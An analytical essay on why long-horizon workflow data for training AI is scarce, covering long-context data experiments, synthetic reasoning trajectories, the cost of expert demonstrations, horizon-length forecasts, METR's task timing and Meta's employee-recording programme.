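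Choosing natural documents with many key tokens raised average scores across lengths by another 3.3 points on RULER and 4.5 on HELMET. *Olmo 3* reports no such benefit over the gzip filter. Jia and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from a rule the Olmo team used in one version, which discarded the top fifth of documents as well as the bottom fifth and so removed those with the most long-range connections. When Jia and colleagues applied this rule, the advantage almost vanished.

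The gains were mainly in looking things up. On HELMET's recall test, accuracy at 128,000 tokens rose from about 63% to 84%. Question answering over long documents changed by about one point at most, and RULER's tests of following a changing value or combining many items showed no consistent improvement. A key token is one that text far back helped to predict, and a repeated name can be enough for that, so finding key tokens doesn't establish whether a document records a decision and its result. The migration leader changed the plan in week six because of something that happened in week two. That is the most useful kind of long-range connection, but the finished system's documentation might mention neither event.

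Artificial long examples have also had mixed results. The exercises inserted into Olmo 3's PDFs helped, but Gao and colleagues found that adding long synthetic instructions and answers during fine-tuning brought no benefit over ordinary short ones.

### Public records that keep some of the process

A few communities do much of their work in public, and their records preserve earlier versions and discussions as well as the product. Programmers who use version control save a project as a series of commits, each with a date, an author, the exact changes and usually a short message. Issue trackers contain bug reports and the discussion that followed. Linux kernel developers have argued over proposed changes on public mailing lists for decades, so the lists also contain rejected proposals and the objections to them. Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of its articles, along with talk pages where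 editors dispute the wording.

*Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026) uses commits to recover some information about the intermediate decisions that research papers omit. Its dataset, ResearchTrails, traces successive changes to methods and experiments through the projects' code repositories. Models trained on these histories got better at handling new research decisions, which is direct evidence that even a partial record of the research process has some training value.

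The records still have large gaps. A commit shows that a researcher replaced one method with another on a certain day, but it may not show the result that prompted the change, and its message may be only "fix". Programmers often merge or rewrite their commits before publishing them, which removes false starts. A Wikipedia history shows what an editor changed but not what the editor read. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of software that repairs code, distinguishes records that pair a reported problem with its fix from traces of steps such as exploring the repository, locating the fault, editing and checking. Issue trackers supply plenty of these pairs but few traces.

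Other records of scientific work have similar weaknesses. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) lists laboratory notebooks, peer reviews, authors' replies and revised manuscripts among the useful ones, but warns that they often omit the alternatives or justify decisions after the fact. It argues that training data should keep abandoned approaches, failed replications and contradictory evidence, which researchers have strong reasons to cut from journal articles.

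Developers can also lose information about process that the public record does contain. Gao and colleagues joined the files of each repository, which kept the code but left out the history of changes to it. Using that history takes more work, such as turning pull requests into training tasks. Public records also cover some fields far better than others. A model can train on years of public mailing list discussions about the Linux kernel, but people rarely conduct hospital mergers or company audits in public, and any fuller records of that work are private.

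### Inventing the reasoning that nobody wrote down

A language model can try to supply the reasoning missing from a finished text. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat a published text as the compressed result of a longer process of thought. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read web pages about mathematics and insert the missing background and steps. One page included an instruction to centre the data before applying a statistical method. The model added that the method finds the direction in which the data vary most, and that uncentred data would give a misleading answer.

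They then trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on the expanded pages. It scored 25.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 5.7% for a model trained on the original pages and 19.4% for one trained on step-by-step paraphrases of them. Rewriting the text clearly therefore accounted for more than two-thirds of the gain, and the inferred thoughts added the last six points. The method doesn't need a stronger model to write the thoughts. In a separate experiment, a small model trained on thoughts it had written itself and improved over at least three rounds.

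*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) reports gains from a similar method on a larger scale, in training runs of up to 100 billion tokens. The gains were largest on tasks that require reasoning. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a version for mid-training, in which a teacher model inserts thoughts throughout a document and leaves the original words unchanged. All these methods fill gaps between one passage and the next, but they are not designed to recover views the author held for months and later dropped.

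In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the work behind whole projects by having a model write an imaginary account of how each of about 300,000 finished code repositories was made. In each account, a main agent works out the requirements and plans which files to create and in what order. Other agents then write the files one at a time, reading earlier files when they need them. To keep the accounts close to the facts, the researchers gave the model the real file structure and replaced the model's code with the real code.

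They also revised the invented thoughts, searching for

z* = the thought z that maximises log p(x | z)

where x is the real code. They kept a new version of a thought only if it made the code that followed easier to predict. The result was four billion tokens of trajectories, or about 13,000 tokens per repository.

Zeng and colleagues then gave an eight-billion-parameter model further training in which 12% of the data was either these trajectories or the original code. With inputs of about 64,000 tokens, the model trained on the revised trajectories scored 61.8 on RULER and 57.8 on HELMET, compared with 61.0 and 57.1 for the model trained on the original code. Training on unrevised trajectories gave a RULER score of 58.1, lower than with the original code. At half that input length, the revised trajectories led the original code by 1.2 points on RULER and 1.7 on HELMET. They also report benefits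 for coding and agent tasks, but the advantage over the original code on long inputs was small.

The method also tends to make the work look tidier than it was. Because the real code replaces whatever the agents write, each file appears in its final form as soon as an agent creates it, and no agent spends three weeks on a design and then abandons it. The revision step adds to this by favouring thoughts that lead straight to the final code. In the second week, a real programmer may have had a different program in mind, but the search would replace those thoughts with something closer to hindsight. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the trajectories contain noise and invented detail. They use the trajectories in continued pretraining, where they expect the larger and more varied data to make such flaws less harmful than in fine-tuning.

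*IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) is designed to limit hindsight. The dataset contains 1,170 research trajectories, built backwards from published papers and proposals. One model writes the steps, including literature searches, notes and the rejection of weak ideas. A second model, which has access to everything, checks that each step follows from what came before and that the known answer hasn't leaked into the early stages. This should prevent the most obvious form of hindsight, in which the imaginary researcher heads straight for a conclusion that nobody had reached yet. But the first model still invents the rejected ideas, and it may choose ones that are easy to dismiss, unlike the excellent-looking ideas that real researchers lose months to.

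How much it matters that a process was invented depends on the work. In mathematics, a model can learn the method from a valid derivation even if the page's author never thought of it that way, which may be why Ruan and colleagues' inserted thoughts worked so well. But the migration leader's reasons depended on facts that nobody could infer from the finished billing system, so a model could only make up plausible reasons. Another model trained on enough of them might learn that projects go more smoothly than they do.

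### The total stock of public text

In *A Stargate for Data*, the blogger willdepue estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of useful public human text. The essay gives no derivation, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude. Hugging Face extracted three trillion tokens from PDFs, about 1% of that estimate.

That total combines tokens from documents as different as forum answers, novels and pages of racing results. If all of it had the same mix of lengths as FineWeb2's German pages, only about 400 billion tokens would be in documents longer than 131,072 tokens. Books and PDFs would raise that figure considerably, but they are mostly long-form data rather than workflow data. willdepue calls the missing material, such as undocumented procedures and unwritten knowledge, the "dark matter" of the internet.

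The total amount of public text could also be large enough while including very few useful records of long projects. Suppose a complete record of a project like the billing migration ran to a million tokens. A million such records would come to one trillion tokens, a third of 1% of the estimated stock. Adding them would barely change the estimate, but it could greatly change what a model could learn about long projects.

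## How cost and the number of examples change with task length

Leading the billing migration takes about 500 working hours, so a million demonstrations of that length would take 500 million hours. At $100 an hour, they would cost $50 billion, compared with $100 million for a million demonstrations of one-hour tasks.

A developer with a fixed budget faces the same trade-off. If the developer can pay for B hours of expert work and each task takes h hours, then

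number of demonstrations = B / h

The table shows what a million hours of work, paid at $100 an hour, would produce. It assumes that each hour of work leaves a 2,000-token record, the rate at which a 500-hour migration would produce a million tokens.

| Task length | Demonstrations | Cost of each | Tokens in each | Tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000,000 | $100 | 2,000 | 2 billion |
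| 8 hours (a working day) | 125,000 | $800 | 16,000 | 2 billion |
| 167 hours (a working month) | about 6,000 | $16,700 | 334,000 | 2 billion |
| 1,000 hours (about six months) | 1,000 | $100,000 | 2 million | 2 billion |

Every row costs $100 million and produces the same number of tokens, but the number of separate projects falls from a million to a thousand by the last row. A developer who counted only tokens would not see this shortage.

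### Why the number of separate projects matters

*Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years*, the 2025 critique that distinguished workflow data from long-form data, argues that training data should be measured by the number of relevant samples as well as by tokens, since a few thousand huge documents would teach a model something very different from 100 billion single words. The critique presents this as an intuition rather than an experimental result, but there is a statistical reason to take it seriously.

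Hours from the same project resemble one another. Hour 300 of the migration involves the same database, colleagues and company rules as hour 30, so it usually adds less than an hour from another company's project would. Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several people in one household, and they estimate the number of independent observations with

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

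Here n is the total number of observations and m is the number in each group. The factor ρ measures how alike the members of a group are, from 0 if they are no more alike than observations from different groups to 1 if they are identical. The formula applies to estimating an average, so it is only a rough guide to training a model. If ρ were 0.1, a million hours of work would be worth about 590,000 independent hours when split into one-day tasks, 57,000 when split into month-long projects, and 9,900 when split into 1,000-hour projects.

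A small set of projects can also leave out rare events. Suppose a key supplier goes bankrupt during one migration in a thousand. A set of 1,000 migrations has a 37% chance of containing no such case, and if it contains one, the model learns from a single person's response at one company. If the thousand projects also had to cover 50 occupations, each occupation would get an average of 20 examples.

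Tests of AI need variety for the same reason. METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, because a narrower set could miss the type of task that the AI fails in real use. A problem that affects one task in a hundred has about a 95% chance of appearing among 300 independent tasks.

### Projects that money cannot shorten

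A larger budget can pay for more projects at once, but a six-month project still takes six months to demonstrate. Adding people might speed it up a little, but the record would then show a differently organised project. Some of the waiting is also part of the work. For example, a mistake in a migration might surface only at the next yearly audit, and spending more would not bring the audit forward.

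The delay also makes it harder to improve the data. A developer who trains on one-day demonstrations and finds that the experts left out their reasons could collect better demonstrations within a week or two. If each demonstration lasts six months, replacing them takes another six months, so the developer gets only four attempts in two years.

Feedback on short tasks can take effect quickly. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) describes the experience of Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist who trained models for Mercor, a company that sells training data. The model learned from her corrections, and within about a week they were no longer necessary.

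Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have 300 years of experience in each job. But no four-month recording could show a six-month project from beginning to end. Today's training methods may need examples of whole projects, though the more efficient learner that Forethought expects might manage with parts of them.

### Effective horizon length

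B/h gives the number of demonstrations a developer can afford, which may be more or less than a model needs. The best-known attempt to relate training needs to task length comes from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Several of her estimates use the formula

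training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of samples the model needs, where K and α are constants estimated from earlier research. H is the effective horizon length, the length of each sample in subjective seconds. The research group Epoch AI describes H as roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. One word may be enough when a model is learning to write grammatical English, but the effects of a change might take years to appear when it is learning to run a company.

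In this formula, the number of samples depends on the size of the model, not the length of the task. For a model of the same size, a task with a horizon 1,000 times as long therefore needs 1,000 times as much experience.

Cotra's worked example is a model that learns to play unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. She assumes a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds, and a model with three billion parameters that performs 10¹¹ operations per subjective second. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the model needs about 65 billion samples, and training takes about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. (The printed formula has 10¹¹ where the number of parameters belongs, but Cotra's total matches three billion parameters.) At a price she called optimistic for 2020, the computation would cost $200 million.

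A model could gather those 65 billion hours by playing on many computers at once, although the computing cost of this trial and error also grows with task length. For people, the same hours would add up to more than seven million years of non-stop play and, at $100 an hour, $6.5 trillion in wages. Human demonstrations are therefore practical only if a model can learn from far fewer of them, for instance because pretraining has already taught it most of what it needs.

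Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. She divided the possibilities into three ranges. The weights below add up to 65% because she gave the remaining 35% to other ways of making the estimate.

| Effective horizon, in subjective time | Central estimate of training computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² operations | 15% |
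| 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ operations | 30% |
| 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ operations | 20% |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 100,000, mostly because of how long it might take to tell whether the model is improving.

### What a long record teaches along the way

At 2,000 tokens an hour, a 1,000-hour record gives the model two million predictions to learn from. Cotra also points out that imitation can shorten the horizon. An expert's next action already reflects years of experience, so a model that copies it doesn't have to wait years to see whether the action was wise. In a customer service call, the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said, which makes the horizon much shorter than the call.

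*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a review by an Epoch AI researcher, applies the same reasoning to running a company. A strategy may take years to produce results, but someone learning the job probably gets much of the relevant feedback far sooner.

The migration contains both kinds of lesson. Suppose the leader repairs 50 faulty database queries, and a test shows within minutes whether each repair worked. A thousand such projects would provide 50,000 examples of repairing queries, but only 1,000 examples of choosing which part of a billing system to move first and dealing with the consequences.

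Cotra gives a formula for mixtures like this. In her example, a simulated creature has to control a complicated body, and earns a reward only if it keeps moving left for 10,000 steps. Controlling the body is hard to learn but gives immediate feedback. Choosing the direction has a horizon of 10,000 steps, but the answer is simple. The effective horizon of the whole task might be

(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

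where N and M represent how much the creature has to learn about movement and about direction. If N is a million and M is 100, the result is about two steps. Something similar may have happened with OpenAI's system for the video game Dota, which played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although Cotra puts a typical game at about 20. Its excellent fast combat made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game.

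How much this helps depends on how complicated the long-range lessons are. A model might learn from a few projects to ask who uses a table before moving it. Learning when to abandon a plan could take many more, because the signs differ from one project to the next. The number needed might also rise with project length, since longer projects can go wrong in more ways. The model in Men and colleagues' crafting world needed a large share of the long tasks, although it had not been pretrained.

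The possible costs therefore vary widely. If a model needs 10,000 demonstrations regardless of task length, moving from one-day tasks to 1,000-hour tasks raises the cost from $8 million to $1 billion. If the number needed is inversely proportional to task length, 80 demonstrations are enough and the cost stays at $8 million.

Existing evidence doesn't settle which is closer to the truth. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* finds some theoretical support for the idea that longer tasks need proportionally more data, especially in reinforcement learning, but calls the experimental evidence inconclusive. It adds that developers can do most of the training on shorter or easier tasks and use long ones only at the end, much as Motwani and colleagues did with chained maths problems. The paper leans towards shorter horizons because researchers have repeatedly found ways to turn long tasks into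 shorter learning problems. That is a good reason not to predict when advanced AI will arrive by multiplying a fixed number of samples by task length, but it doesn't establish that 80 six-month projects would be enough.

### What developers pay for expert work

The market for expert data is already large enough to pay for thousands of long demonstrations. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 a day each, so many probably work part-time. Over a year, it would come to about $1.5 billion. At $100 an hour, that would buy about 15 million hours of work, or 15,000 projects of 1,000 hours each.

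Mercor's rivals are growing too. Human Resources Director reports that annualised revenue at Handshake, a recruitment company that moved into training data, rose from $550 million at the start of 2026 to more than $1 billion in April. Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in October 2025, and by July 2026 it was reportedly discussing a valuation of twice that.

But most of this money doesn't pay for long demonstrations. Contractors also annotate mathematical proofs, mark up legal briefs and grade essays, which they can do in short sessions. OpenAI's Project Mercury is closer to the kind of work the shortage argument is about. According to Forethought, the project has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Such demonstrations could supply what finished spreadsheets lack. If each financial model took 40 hours to build at $100 an hour, 1,000 demonstrations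 would cost $4 million, a modest sum for a leading AI company.

But a financial model is only one part of a company takeover, which can occupy several teams for months. Demonstrating the rest requires clients who change their minds and colleagues who disagree. Some data companies hire people to play these parts. Mercor has also bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds simulated versions of workplace software such as Slack and Salesforce. Role-players make each hour of a demonstration more expensive. If four of them accompanied an expert throughout a 1,000-hour project, a single demonstration would take 5,000 hours of paid work, and a million paid hours would produce only 200 demonstrations.

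The supply of suitable people may run out before the money does. Mercor has advertised for a physicist specialising in general relativity and a doctor with experience of primary care in Rwanda. Such experts might grade answers in the evenings, but a six-month demonstration would often require them to leave their jobs. *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* likewise argues that, beyond some point, the number of willing and qualified people would be the limit.

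### METR's difficulty with long test tasks

METR has had a small version of this problem when timing people on its long test tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, compared with six of the earlier 14, and used estimates for the rest. It gets such estimates from experts or from the time someone took on the task while checking it for faults.

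Paying people is part of the difficulty. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Timing one person on each of 300 such tasks would cost at least $2.4 million and take 48,000 hours, or 24 years of full-time work. Lee doubts that METR could easily find experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, since many would have to quit their jobs. The hardest tasks in METR's suite at the time took people about 30 hours.

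With so few long tasks, each one has a large effect on the result. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimated horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do almost all of it. METR has since added longer tasks.

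The comparison with training data is imperfect. Designing tasks that meet METR's requirements for a fair test is harder than recording ordinary projects, and METR has far less money than a leading AI developer. But METR needs only a few hundred tasks and a reliable completion time for each, while a developer might need thousands of long demonstrations that also show how the experts made their decisions.

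### What 20,000 people could record in a year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) assumes a much larger collection effort. In its scenario for January 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain pays billions of dollars for people to record themselves working on long-horizon tasks. A side note breaks this down as roughly 20,000 full-time workers, each paid $100 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, for a total of $4 billion. In the scenario, that is a tenth of OpenBrain's 2026 spending on computing.

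These workers would record 40 million hours a year. The scenario doesn't specify how long their tasks are, which makes a great difference to the yield:

| Task length | Demonstrations a year |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5,000,000 |
| 167 hours | about 240,000 |
| 1,000 hours | 40,000 |

At 2,000 tokens an hour, the recordings would contain about 80 billion tokens, twice as many as the synthetic trajectories in NVIDIA's mid-training mixture. Forty thousand six-month projects would be a rich collection if they all concerned AI research, but spread over 50 occupations, there would be 800 per occupation, or only 160 if every project needed a team of five. Recording a million migrations would take the same workforce twelve and a half years, even if each migration needed only one person.

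Time would be a tighter limit than money. In *AI 2027*, the first superhuman programmer, Agent-3, appears in March 2027. Workers who started 1,000-hour projects in January 2027 would not finish until about July, so the longest recordings could help train Agent-3 only if they had begun by September 2026. Shorter recordings could still arrive in time, and the scenario also relies heavily on synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Still, after OpenBrain has fully automated coding, it struggles to teach its models research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. *AI 2027* attributes this to longer feedback loops and a lack of data.

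## Recording the context in which work is done

The recordings in *AI 2027* would capture what skilled people do at their computers, but often not why they do it. The reasons may come from an earlier meeting, someone's memory, or an office custom so familiar that nobody mentions it. Scholars call know-how that people use without putting it into words "tacit knowledge". A screen recording can therefore capture every keystroke accurately and still be poor training data.

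### A decision without its reason

Suppose customers complain that a company's invoice page takes nine seconds to load. The page is slow because the software adds up each customer's balance from scratch every time. In a ticket, a colleague proposes the obvious fix, a cache that would store each balance for an hour and show the stored figure. The engineer in charge of the page replies "let's not cache this" and spends two days making the calculation faster instead. She does this because the company promised its largest customer, on a call five months earlier, that the page would always show the current balance, but nobody wrote the promise down.

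A recording of those two days would show the ticket, the reply and the new code. A model trained on it would have to predict the refusal from a screen that gives no grounds for it. Suppose the training data contained many such episodes that looked identical on screen, and that a promise like this one existed in a fifth of them. If engineers refused the cache whenever there was a promise and added it whenever there was none, the best prediction from the screen alone would be

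p(refuse | screen) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

A model that acted on those odds would break four promises out of five, and where no promise existed, it would waste two days of work one time in five. A model that always took the likelier action would break every promise. More recordings of the same kind would only make the 20% estimate more exact. The penalty that training tries to lower could never average less than about 0.5 for this decision, but it could fall almost to zero if the record included the promise.

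Differences between real episodes can make matters worse, because models tend to learn to rely on any visible detail that happens to accompany refusals. If most of the promises concerned billing, the model might learn never to cache anything in billing code, and then reject harmless caches at companies that had made no such promises. If the engineer had written "we can't, because of what we promised in March" and the record contained no trace of that promise, the model would also learn to cite promises it has seen no evidence for.

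Adding a note of the promise to the record would fix the prediction, but it would not teach the model the more useful skill of checking for such promises, because the engineer remembers the promise and never checks. A newcomer would have to ask around, so a recording of a newcomer, though slower and clumsier, might teach a model more about working somewhere unfamiliar.

### What familiarity with a project is worth

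METR put numbers on this as part of its 2025 work on time horizons. It took five recent issues from one of its own code repositories, split one of them in two, and compared the staff who maintained the repository with outside contractors. The contractors were not beginners. METR thought them probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. It reported times for both groups on four tasks:

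| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Extra time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A "no such file" error in a plotting step | 5 min | 81 min | 76 min | 1 |
| Missing weights in a statistical calculation | 20 min | 113 min | 93 min | 0.25 |
| Part of the issue that METR split (contractor did a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 64 min | 1 |
| Simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 88 min | 0.75 |

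A score of 1 means the maintainers could have accepted the work as it was, 0.75 means it had only trivial flaws, and 0.25 means it needed changes first. METR summarises the difference as a factor of 5 to 18. The contractors often got stuck on things the maintainers had long known, such as the purpose of DVC, one of the project's tools.

However, the extra time is between 64 and 93 minutes whether the maintainer took five minutes or 20, so the results fit a fixed delay of about 80 minutes at least as well as they fit a multiple. On a 500-hour migration, an 80-minute delay would be negligible, while a tenfold slowdown would turn the job into 5,000 hours. The true delay is probably somewhere in between, because a long project depends on more history than a five-minute fix but also gives an outsider more time to learn it. Some of the 80 minutes may have nothing to do with context. METR watched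 recordings of people attempting its other tasks and found that on short tasks they spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Familiarity also helped people judge the work. When maintainers scored the same solutions, their scores had correlations of 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for contractors. Maintainers took three and a half minutes per solution, while contractors took eight. A developer who pays outsiders to grade work recorded inside a company should therefore expect noisier grades.

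METR gave the same issues to three AI models from 2024. Their success rates were roughly what the contractors' times would predict, but the maintainers' times predicted them poorly. Adding comments to ten files was among the quickest jobs for a maintainer, yet the models never fully succeeded at it in about 30 attempts. The models had the knowledge of tools and techniques that the contractors lacked, but they struggled with the wider context of a working code base. METR suggests that time horizons may correspond better to the work of someone with little context than to that of an insider. If so, an AI with a two-hour horizon could be expected to manage only jobs in an unfamiliar repository that take its maintainers between seven and 24 minutes.

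### What a usable record needs

The engineer's refusal makes sense only if the record connects the ticket to a call five months earlier. Companies keep messages, files, meeting notes and code in separate systems, and often nothing links a decision to what prompted it. A usable record also keeps each document as it stood at the time, along with who could see it. Otherwise, if someone first writes the promise down a week after the refusal, a training set built from the latest version of every document would show the model a page the engineer could not have read.

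The record also needs the state of every system at each step, including the code, database contents, settings and permissions. Code is the easiest of these to recover, because version control keeps old versions. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes what restoring even the code involves. METR took 18 issues that maintainers of two open-source projects had resolved in 20 minutes to four hours each. For each issue, it restored the version of the code from which the human had started, then built and tested a working setup so that an AI agent could begin at once. It also read all 18 issues to check whether any depended on private email or chat. None seemed to, largely because both projects hold all their discussions in public. The easiest work to restore is therefore likely to depend least on private context.

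Restoring the setting is worth the effort because a recording shows only the path someone took. The engineer never added the cache, so the recording can't show what would have gone wrong. In a working copy of the system, a model could add the cache and run into the problem, but only if the copy includes something that reacts, such as a simulated customer who notices an out-of-date balance. Otherwise, adding the cache would look like a faster way to succeed. The copy also has to hide anything produced after the point it recreates. Several of METR's agents found the human's solution on the code-hosting site GitHub, and METR had to discard those attempts.

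People's judgement is harder to restore. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of well-known open-source projects reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already accepted, and approved 68% of them. METR uses this figure to allow for noise in the maintainers' decisions, but some of the rejections may also reflect standards that had since changed, or reasons for the original decision that nobody had recorded.

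### Meta's recording of its own staff

In April 2026, Meta began recording ordinary office work by its employees in the United States, using software called the Model Capability Initiative. The software was to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on their work computers, according to a memo to employees seen by Reuters. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the memo. It said the recordings would help models improve at basic computer tasks they handled poorly, such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and that employees could help just by doing their daily work. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the software ran across hundreds of websites, including GitHub and the workplace chat service Slack.

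Choosing from a dropdown menu takes seconds and requires almost no context, so Meta's stated purpose had little to do with long projects, but its larger aim did. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) quotes a memo by Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, which The Verge reported on 22 April. Bosworth described a future in which "our agents primarily do the work" while people direct, review and help them improve.

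Employees objected at once. When one asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied that there was no such option on a work laptop. His reply drew crying, shocked and angry emojis, according to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*. By early June more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against the programme, and the number later passed 1,800. They feared that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared that they were training their own replacements. Two days after the first reports, Meta had announced that it would cut about a tenth of its workforce. In June it made some concessions, letting employees pause the recording for half an hour at a time and ask for a permanent exemption, according to Hale (2026) in *'We have heard your concerns'*.

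A few weeks later, on 22 June, Meta announced a pause in the programme for a different reason. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) reports that anyone at the company had been able to read some of the collected data, reportedly including private conversations, performance data and transcriptions. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the material. According to Quartz (2026), Meta rated the exposure a 2 on its internal scale for security events, which runs from 0 (most severe) to 5 (least severe). The programme was still suspended in September. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta said participation would be optional if the recordings resumed, and that it has not said whether it ever trained a model on them.

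The recordings lasted about nine weeks, so they could not have followed a three-month migration from beginning to end. The half-hour pauses would also have left out important context, because people are most likely to press pause during a conversation about a colleague's performance or a dispute with a client, and those conversations often explain what happens next. The private conversations and transcriptions that caused the alarm in June were probably also the part of the collection that best explained why people acted as they did.

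### Work from earlier jobs, and who may share it

Developers have also asked people for work they have already done. Roytburg mentions January 2026 reports that OpenAI, through the training-data company Handshake, was asking contractors for real documents from previous jobs. According to the news site Storyboard18, the contractors describe a task and upload the actual file, such as a presentation, spreadsheet or code repository, not a summary. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* adds that they supply the original request, to capture some of the workplace context. It also reports that OpenAI provides a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help them remove private and proprietary information.

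A request with its result is more useful than a finished file by itself, but it still lacks the drafts, objections and changes of plan. Scrubbing the record to remove identifying details can take out more of the context. For example, a migration plan might leave the Oslo office's tables until last because Oslo closes its accounts in March. The reason for that order stays clear if the contractor doing the scrubbing replaces every name consistently, but is lost if the contractor deletes the names and dates.

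Contractors also seldom own what they made for an employer. Legal experts cited by Storyboard18 see significant intellectual property risks in relying on contractors to recognise and remove confidential data. An employer that licensed its own archive would be in a stronger legal position, but the archive would still contain clients' secrets and messages from employees who never agreed to their use in training. For these reasons, companies rarely release complete archives. The best-known exception is a set of roughly half a million emails from about 150 Enron employees, which a US regulator released in 2003 while investigating the company.

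Privacy law limits what even a willing employer can do. The Next Web notes that the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, sets strict conditions for processing personal data and treats employees' consent as doubtful because employers have so much power over them. Meta's programme covered only staff in the United States. Making such a programme optional answers part of the objection but leaves the record less complete, since most long projects involve several people. If each member of a ten-person team had an 80% chance of volunteering, independently of the others, the chance that all ten would volunteer is only about 11%.

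Paid demonstrators like those in *AI 2027* avoid most of these problems because they agree to be recorded and can work on projects invented for the purpose. But an invented project lacks the history of a real one, such as a phone call from five months earlier, unless someone invents that too.

### Patel's case for learning on the job

If good records of company life will always be scarce, a model might have to pick up the missing context after training, as a new employee does. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that this is the only way to get it. Developers currently try to build skills in beforehand, through mid-training and environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that all this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that if they won't, AI that can do nearly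 all office work is not close.

Patel's main example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that a model for it would be easy to train. Patel thinks this misses why people are worth employing. A person can learn such a task from a few words of correction, whereas it wouldn't be worthwhile to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the lab's next small task. At $10,000 a pipeline, automating a job with a hundred such tasks would cost $1 million. The tasks also differ between people and from day to day, so Patel concludes that no set of skills fixed in advance could automate even one job.

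He makes an exception for common tools such as browsers and terminals, which a developer can sensibly teach once for every copy of a model. For the rest, he expects "continual learning", the ability to keep learning from experience after release, to arrive gradually and take another five to ten years to reach the human level. He thinks agents could plausibly learn in many different workplaces and bring their lessons back to a central model. That could yield far more experience of real companies than any recording programme has, although employers who would not hand over recordings might object to this too.

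Patel's dilemma is weaker than it looks. A developer might build skills into a model beforehand because they are useful now, regardless of what it expects from continual learning later. But his point about company-specific knowledge doesn't depend on the dilemma and is the stronger part of the essay.

### Whether supplied context is enough

One reply is that a model need not be retrained to learn about a company. If an agent can search the company's files and messages, ask colleagues questions, and make good use of the answers, then a promise to a customer only has to be somewhere the agent can find it. Public or artificial examples might teach a model the general skill of using the context it is given, without records from any particular workplace. METR reasoned similarly when it chose one month of working time as a milestone for AI. New employees begin to finish settling in after about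 a month, so an AI that can handle month-long tasks might be able to acquire context as they do.

Experiments from 2026 give this reply some support. In Nie and colleagues' table-sorting tasks, a large model solved most of the longest tasks without training. A small trained model also did so once the researchers hid the tables it didn't need. But the researchers had given both models all the relevant information, and had also picked it out for the small one. Finding information and using it also seem to be separate skills, since Jia and colleagues' training documents improved models' ability to find information far more than their ability to use it.

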